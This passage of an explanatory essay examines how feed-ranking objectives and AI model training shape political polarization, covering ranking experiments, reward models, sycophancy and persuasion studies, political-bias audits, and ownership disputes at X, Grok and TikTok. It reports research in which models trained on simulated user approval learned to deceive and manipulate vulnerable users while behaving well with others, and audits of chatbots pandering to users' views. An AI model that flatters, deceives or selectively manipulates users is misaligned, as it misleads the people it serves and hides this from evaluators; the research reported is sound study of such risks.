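The last method aims to show people good arguments that their own side tends to overlook. To compare methods, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each condition and checked which group's spread of beliefs shrank more on opinion questions, or which group's errors fell more on forecasts. The table shows how often the method at the top of each column beat the method in each row, so 50% would be a tie.

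| Compared with | Bridging: more agreement | Intelligence-based: more accurate group average | Intelligence-based: more accurate individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Plain engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Random choice | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Personalized engagement did worst on every measure, yet people rated its posts the most insightful and upvoted them the most. A company that judged its feed by those reactions would have picked the method that left its users most divided and least accurate.

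In one experiment, bridging produced more agreement than personalized engagement but less than picking posts at random. This may be due to the particular formula, which rewarded an even ratio of upvotes from the two parties, however few the upvotes. Under that formula, a dull post that 5% of each party likes would beat the councillor's post, which 50% of one party and 40% of the other approve of. The product and minimum rules would rank the councillor's post first. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this version of bridging than against bridging in general.

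The intelligence-based method did much worse than plain engagement ranking, whose posts readers found the least civil and most emotional. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* says that the intelligence-based method improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures it did so only compared with personalized engagement ranking. There were just three forecasts, so luck could also explain much of the result. For example, plain engagement ranking would do well if the most provocative posts about July's temperature happened to argue for the correct answer.

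Burton and colleagues call some of the effects large, but their effect sizes compare groups of 100 people. Group averages vary roughly a tenth as much as individual answers, so the same small shift per person looks about ten times bigger when measured in standard deviations. Their effect of 0.53 standard deviations for bridging relative to personalized engagement therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.027 from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. The changes were also only immediate reactions to three posts. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) notes that effects varied by topic and quotes Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of the researchers, calling the algorithms "highly simplified".

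### Comparing the sizes of effects

An older field experiment is easier to compare with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) tested whether news from the other side makes people less hostile. After a survey in early 2018, Facebook users saw an offer to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets or up to four conservative ones, such as MSNBC or Fox News. About half subscribed to at least one. Facebook's algorithm then determined which of those outlets' posts they saw.

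About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. The gap between how people rated the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller among those offered outlets from the other side than among those offered outlets from their own side. Among people who subscribed because of the offer, Levy estimates a difference of 0.96 degrees. Their political opinions did not detectably change. These results differ from those of Bail's experiment, in which Republicans became more conservative, perhaps because Levy's participants chose to subscribe to ordinary news outlets instead of being paid to follow an account.

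Levy mainly compares people offered news from their own side with people offered news from the other side, so part of the difference could come from people's own outlets making them colder toward the opposing party. Comparisons with people who got no offer suggest that most of the difference came from the other side's outlets making people warmer. Levy treats this as tentative because people who got no offer were more likely to answer the second survey.

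Psychologists and political scientists have found larger effects with one-sitting exercises, such as watching a video or talking to someone from the other party. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled results from 77 such treatments in 25 studies. The treatments reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the effect decayed within two weeks.

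| Study | What changed | Effect in degrees | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Gap 1.5 smaller | Weeks to months into continued use |
| Levy, everyone with an offer | News from the other side instead of one's own | Gap 0.58 smaller | About two months after the offer |
| Levy, subscribers | The same | Gap 0.96 smaller | About two months after the offer |
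| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts on X | Opponents rated 2.1 warmer | After a week |
| Holliday and colleagues | One-off exercises | Animosity 5.4 lower | Decays within two weeks |

The 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues found and the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found measure different things, although Stray and colleagues describe the results as similar. The 2.1 degrees is a change in warmth towards opponents alone, while the 1.5 degrees also includes people cooling towards their own side. If about half of the 1.5 comes from warmth towards opponents, as the index suggests, the comparable figure is below one degree, which is closer to Levy's result. It makes sense that feeds people used for a few minutes a day had less effect than removing nearly all hostile posts in the middle of a campaign.

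### Whether a small effect matters

A small effect can matter if it lasts. Suppose a one-off exercise lowers animosity by 5.4 degrees and the effect fades linearly to zero over two weeks. The average reduction is 2.7 degrees over 14 days, or about 38 degree-days. A feed that keeps animosity 1.5 degrees lower reaches the same total after 25 days and nearly 550 degree-days after a year. A platform can also change the feed for all its users at once, whereas somebody has to persuade each person to do an exercise.

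Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting change will probably require attention to political elites and to the incentives that feed the conflict. Stray and colleagues argue that a ranking algorithm is one of these incentives. They expect system-level effects to add to the 1.5-degree effect, which reflects only changes to the feeds of a few thousand people.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's experiment does not support its announcement's description of the effects of an algorithmic change as "permanent, and potentially compounding". The researchers measured attitudes while the new rankings were still running, so they can't say what happens when the rankings stop. Their main estimate combines the two follow-up surveys and does not show whether the effect grew between them. Evidence from one-off exercises gives little reason to expect compounding, since Holliday and colleagues found that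 repeating them as "booster shots" did not make the reductions substantially larger or longer-lasting. A feed that people see every day might maintain its effect without increasing it.

Part of the case against such objectives is that a reduction of 1.5 degrees leaves more than 96% of the 40-degree gap in place. Stray and colleagues point out that this reduction reverses two and a half years of the usual increase, which is 0.6 degrees a year. But if the other causes of that increase continue and the feed's effect stays constant, the gap will return to its original size in two and a half years. The comparison also depends on the survey used. Levy's lower estimate of the rise between 1996 and 2016 is 3.83 degrees, or about 0.2 a year, and at that rate 1.5 degrees would equal nearly eight years of increase.

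A more serious objection is that feeling thermometer ratings changed but support for political violence and empathy with opponents did not. As Stray and colleagues acknowledge, researchers disagree about whether dislike of the other party leads people to accept violence or undemocratic behaviour. If it doesn't, a slightly smaller gap in those ratings is worth having mainly for its own sake, and a platform would have to weigh it against the slightly worse experience its users reported.

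No one has yet tested the hope that a new ranking would have larger effects if a whole platform adopted it. People might respond by writing more constructive posts, or by writing bridging-bait, which presents the same attacks in the form of compassion and personal stories. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for everyone in some regions but not in others, then surveying people in both for a year or more.

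## What AI assistants are trained for, and how that bears on polarization

A feed's ranking system chooses among posts people have already written, while an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes the text itself, for one reader at a time. An assistant's objective therefore affects what people read more directly than a feed's does. If a resident asks an assistant whether the councillor's road is worth building, the neighbours don't see the answer, which may depend on political views the resident revealed earlier in the conversation.

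### How an assistant gets its objective

The language model behind an assistant first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes how developers then turn it into an assistant. They train it on questions paired with good answers. Next, people rank several answers to the same question, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly on the reward model.

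AI models now make some of these comparisons in place of people. Developers also write down principles for good answers, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Some have also trained models on usage data, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After training, a company can steer answers with a system prompt, which is instructions the model receives before each conversation. Owners and governments can use any of these steps to influence a model's politics.

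Reward models commonly rely on this formula:

probability that a rater prefers answer B to answer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of B − reward of A))

Suppose a user asks whether the other party is to blame for the town's traffic. Answer A sets out the evidence for and against, while answer B simply agrees with the user. If raters prefer answer B in 55% of comparisons, the reward model learns to score it 0.2 higher. Training favours whichever answer scores higher, so a slight preference among raters can give the assistant a strong tendency to agree with users. Developers usually penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour, which weakens this effect without removing it.

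### Training for approval

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that raters prefer answers that agree with them, and users seem to have the same preference. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In the 2025 preprint, participants who consulted an AI about a personal conflict rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality. Few of those conflicts were about politics, but a company that trained on such ratings would get an assistant that was more sycophantic on every subject.

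Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models directly on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users whose approval they could win that way. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a test on typical users would have missed the problem. Filtering the training data with another AI model helped in some settings and backfired in others. The result resembles Russell's argument about recommenders, except that these models exploited users' existing weaknesses and did not need to change their tastes first.

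A milder case appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days because its answers had become too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

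### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

Steve Rathje, who led the 2021 study of out-group words, later tested how agreement from AI affects political attitudes. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design.

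In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, some with one instructed to validate their views, and some with one instructed to question them. A control group talked with the chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare instead of gun control. The third, with 1,183 people, added Claude and Gemini and varied whether the chatbot supplied facts.

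*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that talking to the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. If each side of an issue moved 2.68 points away from the middle of a 100-point scale, the distance between them would grow by about 5.4 points, an increase in ideological polarization.

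Unprompted GPT-4o did not significantly increase extremity. The experiments therefore show what a deliberately sycophantic assistant can do in a brief conversation. The effect of ordinary products depends on how sycophantic they are.

In the third experiment, the agreeing chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing one, but only when both supplied facts. People's enjoyment, by contrast, came mainly from validation. A chatbot might therefore be able to keep the friendly manner that users enjoy while giving them evidence from both sides, but no experimental condition combined the two.

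A company that relies only on user approval is unlikely to choose that design. People preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to use them. They also judged those chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased, so the version that made users more extreme would score better in a survey asking them whether an assistant is fair.

Even true statements can have this effect. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) formally models how sycophancy raises people's confidence without bringing them closer to the truth. Suppose one resident thinks there is a 60% chance that the new road will reduce traffic, and another thinks there is a 40% chance. Each asks an assistant for evidence and gets three facts that support their own guess. If each resident treats every fact as twice as likely to turn up if their guess is right as if it is wrong, the first becomes 92% confident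 that the road will reduce traffic and the second 92% confident that it won't. Both are wrong to treat the facts as a fair sample, because the assistant would have found supporting facts for either guess.

An earlier British trial found no such effect. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,711 people research political topics with GPT-4o, some versions of which were instructed to be sycophantic or persuasive. The instructions made no detectable difference to beliefs. But these participants were checking factual claims, while Rathje's were discussing their opinions. The researchers also counted a change in extremism only when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale, so they would not have counted a move from mild to strong agreement, which is the change Rathje's team was looking for.

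### Accuracy and shared facts

An assistant trained for accuracy could have the opposite effect. The philosopher Dan Williams argued this in a March 2026 essay, which the news site Hvylya summarises. He builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's idea that language models are an "epistemically converging" technology, which brings people's views of reality closer together. On this account, social media rewards division and negativity, while developers build language models to give accurate, balanced answers in line with expert opinion. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* credits Williams with the word "technocratising" for this effect.

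John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tested the idea in 2026 using tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society. All the chatbots he examined nudged conversations away from extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right. This is evidence about what chatbots write, which may not change readers' views, since readers may resist the nudge or never ask a chatbot about these topics.

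In Luettgau and colleagues' first trial, 1,147 people in Britain used either a chatbot or a search engine to research claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice or Covid-19 policy. Research increased belief in true claims and reduced belief in false ones by almost the same amount with either tool. The estimated difference between the tools was 0.02, compared with an overall effect of 0.26 on the same scale. Chatbot users finished 6–10% sooner. So assistants can draw people towards shared facts, but on this evidence they do it no better than the searches they often replace. They might have more of an advantage where they replace time spent on a social feed.

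*AI Pandering* (2026), an audit published the same month as Williams's essay, found evidence to the contrary. The researchers had language models pose as users with different political views and hold long conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users hinted at their views without stating an ideology. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view. They also varied which news sources they recommended and how confident they sounded about the same facts, depending on the user. Penn State researchers also found that models mirrored a user's politics more when they could accurately infer those politics from the conversation.

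Both findings could be true. Take two users at 1 and 9 on a 10-point political scale and an assistant whose default answer is at 5. If the assistant adapts to each user, it might give the first an answer at 3.5 and the second an answer at 6.5. Each answer is more moderate than its reader, as Burn-Murdoch found, but is also closer to that reader than the default answer. If both users move halfway towards the answer they get, the gap between them falls from 8 to 5.5. If both had received the default answer, the gap would have fallen to 4. In this example, mirroring weakens the convergence but doesn't reverse it. Rathje's results suggest that an assistant that supplied evidence only for the user's side could move the two users further apart.

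### Measuring political even-handedness

Accuracy gives little guidance on questions of value, such as whether quicker journeys justify cutting down a wood. On such questions, OpenAI and Anthropic say they want their assistants to be even-handed, and both published tests of this in late 2025.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each with five versions ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

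- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among earlier models, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the earlier models. Charged liberal questions distorted answers more than charged conservative ones did.

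OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users showed signs of political bias, but most of the responses it counted had nothing to do with politics. If 5.75% were on political subjects, which was the share of American conversations with Claude in September 2026, the rate among political responses could be as high as 0.17%. That is still low, but the estimate relies on an OpenAI model to apply OpenAI's definition of bias.

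Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to pairs of requests on one topic from opposing sides, such as essays for and against a healthcare policy. A pair counts as even-handed if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness verdicts 92% of the time. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated pairs even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

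An assistant can get a perfect score on this measure and still polarize people. It could write an equally persuasive one-sided case for every Republican and Democrat who asks, giving each the kind of selective facts that made Rathje's participants more extreme. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%. A higher rate is not always better, because many of the requests were for persuasive essays or jokes, where the user may want the other side left out. OpenAI's test covers part of the problem of one-sided answers by penalizing those that amplify the user's stance.

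Both tests also grade single answers to short prompts, mostly about American politics. OpenAI left out web search, which affects the sources an answer relies on. Neither covered what happens once an assistant has learned the user's politics.

Timoneda's audit, published in September 2026, did. It consisted of 7,500 conversations with six newer models, in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned view through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion the models behaved very differently:

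- OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered everyone and shifted towards each user's view.
- Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position with anyone.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, though its answers did not move towards their views.
- xAI's Grok 4.3 accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

A single bias score hides differences between the answers a model gives liberals and conservatives. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), a model that gives liberals an answer of 8 and conservatives an answer of 2 averages 5, the same as a model that gives everyone a 5. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests that scores on standard political questionnaires may also partly reflect what the model infers from the questions about the asker's politics.

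Every model in Timoneda's audit agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of agreeing with users. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six models gave every user essentially the same firm answer, which supports the argument about shared facts on questions with well-established answers. The audit used about 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and user, so Claude's 35% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Timoneda accessed the commercial models through the developer interface, where answers can differ from those in the consumer apps because the system prompts differ.

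### Persuasion

A company could also train an assistant to change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalising arguments and using larger models mattered less. The methods that increased persuasion worked largely by getting models to supply more information, but they also made the claims less accurate. If training rewards a model only for how much people change their minds, a false claim gets the same reward as an equally persuasive true one.

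*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now beat even skilled human persuaders in written conversation. But researchers typically pay people to discuss politics in such experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tests what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes.

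For one study, researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and phone access, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the normal chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

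| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations with the hidden version, and 40% of its users never saw a mention of it. This rarity explains only part of the difference, because among people who received a hidden argument as a result of their assignment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers asked about attitudes immediately after the open conversation, which also favoured it. Among people who had an opening for a hidden argument in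 the last 24 hours, the effect of being assigned the hidden version was 0.099 standard deviations, although these people may differ from the rest.

Users with the hidden version were also more likely to call the chatbot biased and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that strong persuasion is hard to hide and could lose a company customers.

This deterrent probably wouldn't stop an assistant from polarizing people by agreeing with them. The hidden instructions always opposed the user's view, so if they had worked well, supporters and opponents of basic income would have moved closer together. Instructions to reinforce each user's view would push the groups apart. Rathje's participants also saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased. Training for approval also discourages open disagreement. When Velez and colleagues generated alternative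 replies to the same opening messages, an open-source reward model scored the subtle replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the openly persuasive ones.

Assistants can also influence people without discussing politics with them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research in which AI writing suggestions nudged people's views even when they ignored the suggestions. This could affect people who never ask a chatbot about politics but use one to write about a social issue.

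### Mediators and unexpected partisans

An assistant can also aim for agreement within a group instead of one user's approval. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mediator for small groups discussing divisive British political questions. Each member wrote an opinion. One model drafted several group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

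This method resembles bridging-based ranking, but works on newly written text. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups often moved towards a shared position. The AI did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The participants had also come to deliberate, and people arguing online may be less willing to accept a common statement.

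Later experiments have tested AI conversation as a way to improve feelings between groups:

- *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared an AI partner that tried to win a debate with one that looked for common ground, and found that the effects on attitudes towards the opposing group depended on the type of dialogue.
- *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a party identity and had it defy stereotypes, either by disagreeing with people from its own party or by agreeing with people from the other one.
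- Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, report that simulated contact with the other party through a chatbot reduced hostility.

Such conversations could reach many people cheaply, but users would have to choose to talk to a chatbot that speaks for the other party. Their preference for agreeable chatbots suggests that many would not.

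### Long-term use and advertising

The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues is a rare test of political effects over more than a few conversations. Its weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. However, it covered one issue that few Americans feel strongly about and tested opposition, not agreement. Nobody has run a similar experiment in which an assistant affirms people's politics for months and remembers what they said. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed users of sycophantic AI for three weeks, but it measured their relationships, not their politics.

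*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people will go on consuming little political news. Usage data support the premise. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. But reinforcement is a worry when the assistant is sycophantic, and a small share of conversations can be a large number when hundreds of millions of people use these products.

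Advertising has begun to give assistants some of the same incentives as feeds. OpenAI started testing labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers in the United States in early 2026. When it announced the plan in January, it promised that ads would not influence answers or appear near political topics, and that it would not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Anthropic said in February that Claude would stay free of ads.

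Companies that show ads alongside a chatbot's answers have an incentive to lengthen conversations, even if advertisers cannot influence the answers, because each further answer is another place to show an ad. *AI Pandering* calls chatbots "engagement-optimized", but its audit examined their answers and could not show what the companies had trained them to maximise. The GPT-4o episode is firmer evidence that user reactions have been used in training, though it concerned approval ratings and not time spent. Outsiders cannot check whether companies now train for engagement too, because the companies keep their reward models and most of their training data private.

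## Who sets the objective and whose interests it serves

Companies keep reward models and most ranking weights private, so outsiders rarely learn who chose an objective or why. News reports, leaked documents and court cases reveal some of this. Inside a company, engineers propose the weights, executives approve them and the owner can overrule everyone. Advertisers, authors and users can only press for changes, while governments can sometimes require them.

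### Engineers and product managers

Engineers usually choose ranking weights by A/B test. Managers judge their work by the company's metrics, so they want those metrics to rise. Their interest differs from the public's wherever the metrics omit something the public cares about. If a new weight on replies makes people use the app 1% more and like their political opponents slightly less, the test measures only the first effect.

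A company can also add metrics for particular groups or people. The code that Twitter released in 2023 contained labels for Democratic authors, Republican authors and Elon Musk ("author_is_elon"), who had bought the company in 2022. Robison (2023), in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’*, reports that comments in the code described the labels as purely for metrics, to avoid changes that hurt one group more than another. Engineers could use the party labels to check a change for political bias before releasing it. They could also use Musk's label to spot and drop a change that reduced his reach, though the code doesn't show whether they ever did. Musk said he hadn't known about the labels.

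Employees who object have little power. Facebook's researchers warned that its 2018 formula rewarded outrage, but the company resisted broad changes. *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, an article in the tech newsletter Platformer, reports that Musk fired one of Twitter's two remaining principal engineers in early 2023, after the engineer told him that views of Musk's posts were falling partly because people had lost interest in him.

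### X under Elon Musk

Most owners want profit. An owner with full control can also pursue attention or political influence, even at the company's expense.

Platformer's report, based on interviews and internal documents, describes the clearest case. In February 2023, a post by President Joe Biden about the Super Bowl got nearly 29 million views, while a similar one by Musk got 9.1 million. About 80 people then worked to increase the reach of Musk's posts, under threat of dismissal. By the next afternoon, the system was multiplying the scores of his posts by 1,000 and exempting them from the rules that keep one account from dominating the feed.

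Under the 2023 weights, the attack on the other party in the earlier example scored 0.42. A post that a user had a 0.2% chance of liking and no chance of replying to would score 0.001. Multiplying that score by 1,000 would raise it to 1, more than twice the attack's score.

Some engineers thought there was a real fault, because by one internal estimate Musk's posts appeared only about half as often as they should have. Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 doesn't multiply its reach by 1,000, but a factor that large is hard to explain as a fix for that fault. Platformer says the company later lowered the factor without removing it.

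Musk called the article "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee, according to *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023). Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* quotes a post in which he said six months of likes and views disproved the claim but conceded there had been a brief bug. *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023) describes data collected at Queensland University of Technology that fit Platformer's account. The evidence for a temporary boost is therefore good, but nobody outside the company knows when it ended.

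#### Musk's reach in 2024

The evidence that X favoured Musk during the 2024 election campaign is much more indirect. The media researchers Graham and Andrejevic compared engagement with Musk's account and other prominent accounts, then compared Republican-leaning accounts with Democratic-leaning ones. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* quotes their finding that engagement with every account they examined jumped around mid-July, which they suggest reflects a platform-wide change by X. The jump coincided with Musk's endorsement of Donald Trump on 13 July.

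But Musk made that endorsement shortly after the attempt on Trump's life, which would have sent people to X and to political accounts whatever the algorithm did. The endorsement also made Musk news, so comparing him with other famous users doesn't rule out a surge of interest in him. Public engagement counts alone can't distinguish such a surge from a change in ranking.

Researchers can study X's ranking more directly by creating test accounts and recording what X shows them. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 test accounts for six weeks before the election. New accounts that had given X no political signals saw more right-leaning content. This shows that the output tilted right, but not that anyone ordered the tilt. A formula that ignores politics will also produce a tilt if conservatives post more or get more engagement.

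Twitter's ranking already favoured the right before Musk bought the company. In *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter*, Twitter researchers Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) reported on an experiment that had kept nearly two million accounts on a chronological feed. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left. The researchers could not say why. So the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured in 2023 is not by itself evidence that Musk interfered, although he may have increased it.

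#### Changes to Grok's instructions

The changes to Grok, xAI's assistant, are easier to document because its system prompt is a short text that people can read. In February 2025, users found an instruction in the prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated replies. The company attributed this to another unauthorised change and started publishing its prompts.

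In June 2025, Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent than left-wing violence in recent years. Musk called the answer false and wrote that he was working on it. By early July, Grok's published prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and xAI removed the instruction and apologised. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right.

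Musk's public statements suggest that he wanted Grok's politics to change, but they don't show that he ordered the February or May edits, or that he wanted the results of the July one. Whatever his role, a few sentences in a prompt changed the political answers of a product with millions of users, and no one outside the company had a say in the change.

### TikTok's algorithm after the sale

Congress passed a law in 2024 that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban. Lawmakers feared that China's government could use TikTok's algorithm to influence what 170 million Americans watch. In January 2026, ByteDance moved the business into a joint venture in which it kept almost 20%, and Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%.

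ByteDance still owns TikTok's algorithm and licenses it to the U.S. joint venture. According to Silver Lake's copy of the announcement, the venture will retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data, inside Oracle's cloud. Oracle can audit what the algorithm does but cannot change it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*.

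Senator Edward Markey (2026) questioned both safeguards in a letter to the venture's president. He cited a government estimate that TikTok runs on two billion lines of code, which would take three years to review. Even then, reviewers might not be able to tell a commercial adjustment from a political one. He also asked whether "retraining" covers the whole recommendation system or only parts of it.

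American officials and litigants disagree about who is now in control. In July, the Justice Department (2026) advised the White House, which had approved the deal, that the venture operates independently of ByteDance and has revised the algorithm. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a filing by investors in TikTok's competitors, alleges that the venture and ByteDance still work closely together and that Trump steered the sale to his allies. Those investors would gain if TikTok lost market share. None of these documents shows that anyone has used the algorithm for propaganda since the sale.

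The dispute is about who controls the algorithm and has hardly addressed its objective. Markey asked detailed questions, but none about what the algorithm maximises. The new owners could meet every demand for independence from China and still rank videos by expected engagement, or by criteria that suit their own politics.

### Advertisers and authors

Advertisers want attention from likely customers, and they don't want their brands to appear beside hateful content. Keeping brands away from such content sometimes serves the public too, but a platform can do it by showing less politics of any kind, including a councillor's explanation of her vote. Advertisers also have limited power over a platform that has millions of small ones. In July 2020, more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest hateful content, but its revenue for that quarter still rose 22% from a year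 earlier.

People who post on platforms want their posts to be widely seen. Most can only adapt to the ranking or leave, but politicians can also legislate. In 2021, Florida passed a law to bar large platforms from using their algorithms to raise or lower posts by or about election candidates. Candidates stood to gain from the law, which would have protected their attacks on the other party as much as their other posts. It would also have kept platforms from applying most objectives designed to reduce hostility, at least to candidates' posts.

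### What users say they want

More Americans prefer chronological feeds (46%) than algorithmic ones (26%), according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026). The heaviest users lean toward algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%. That six-point lead could be chance unless YouGov interviewed at least about 870 heavy users. The difference between heavy users and the public as a whole, which prefers chronological feeds by 20 points, is less likely to be chance.

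Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) takes YouGov's data as a sign that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. But people who already like algorithmic feeds may spend more time on them. Age could also explain part of the difference, since Sky TG24 reports a strong link between age and a preference for chronological order. Whatever the reason, an engagement objective gives heavy users' tastes more weight than a survey does.

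Platforms have an answer to such polls. Meta and others have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but engage less when they get one, as Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram confirmed the drop in use. Hutchinson asks whether less scrolling would be bad for anyone but the platforms. People may use such a feed less because they find it dull, or because they stop when they have seen enough.

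In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, 69% of Americans said that social media companies have too much power in politics, while 6% said they have too little (St. Aubin, 2026, *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much*). For news organisations, 55% said too much. These answers suggest that many people would distrust a political aim that a company chose alone, even a benevolent one, though they don't show which objective a company should adopt.

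### Sliders, prompts and outside feeds

A company could let each user set the objective. In June 2026, after Musk wrote that X needed "a complete overhaul of the algorithm", Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, showed a prototype in which a user tells Grok what to show more of. Grok then sets sliders for subjects such as science and sport, and the user can adjust them.

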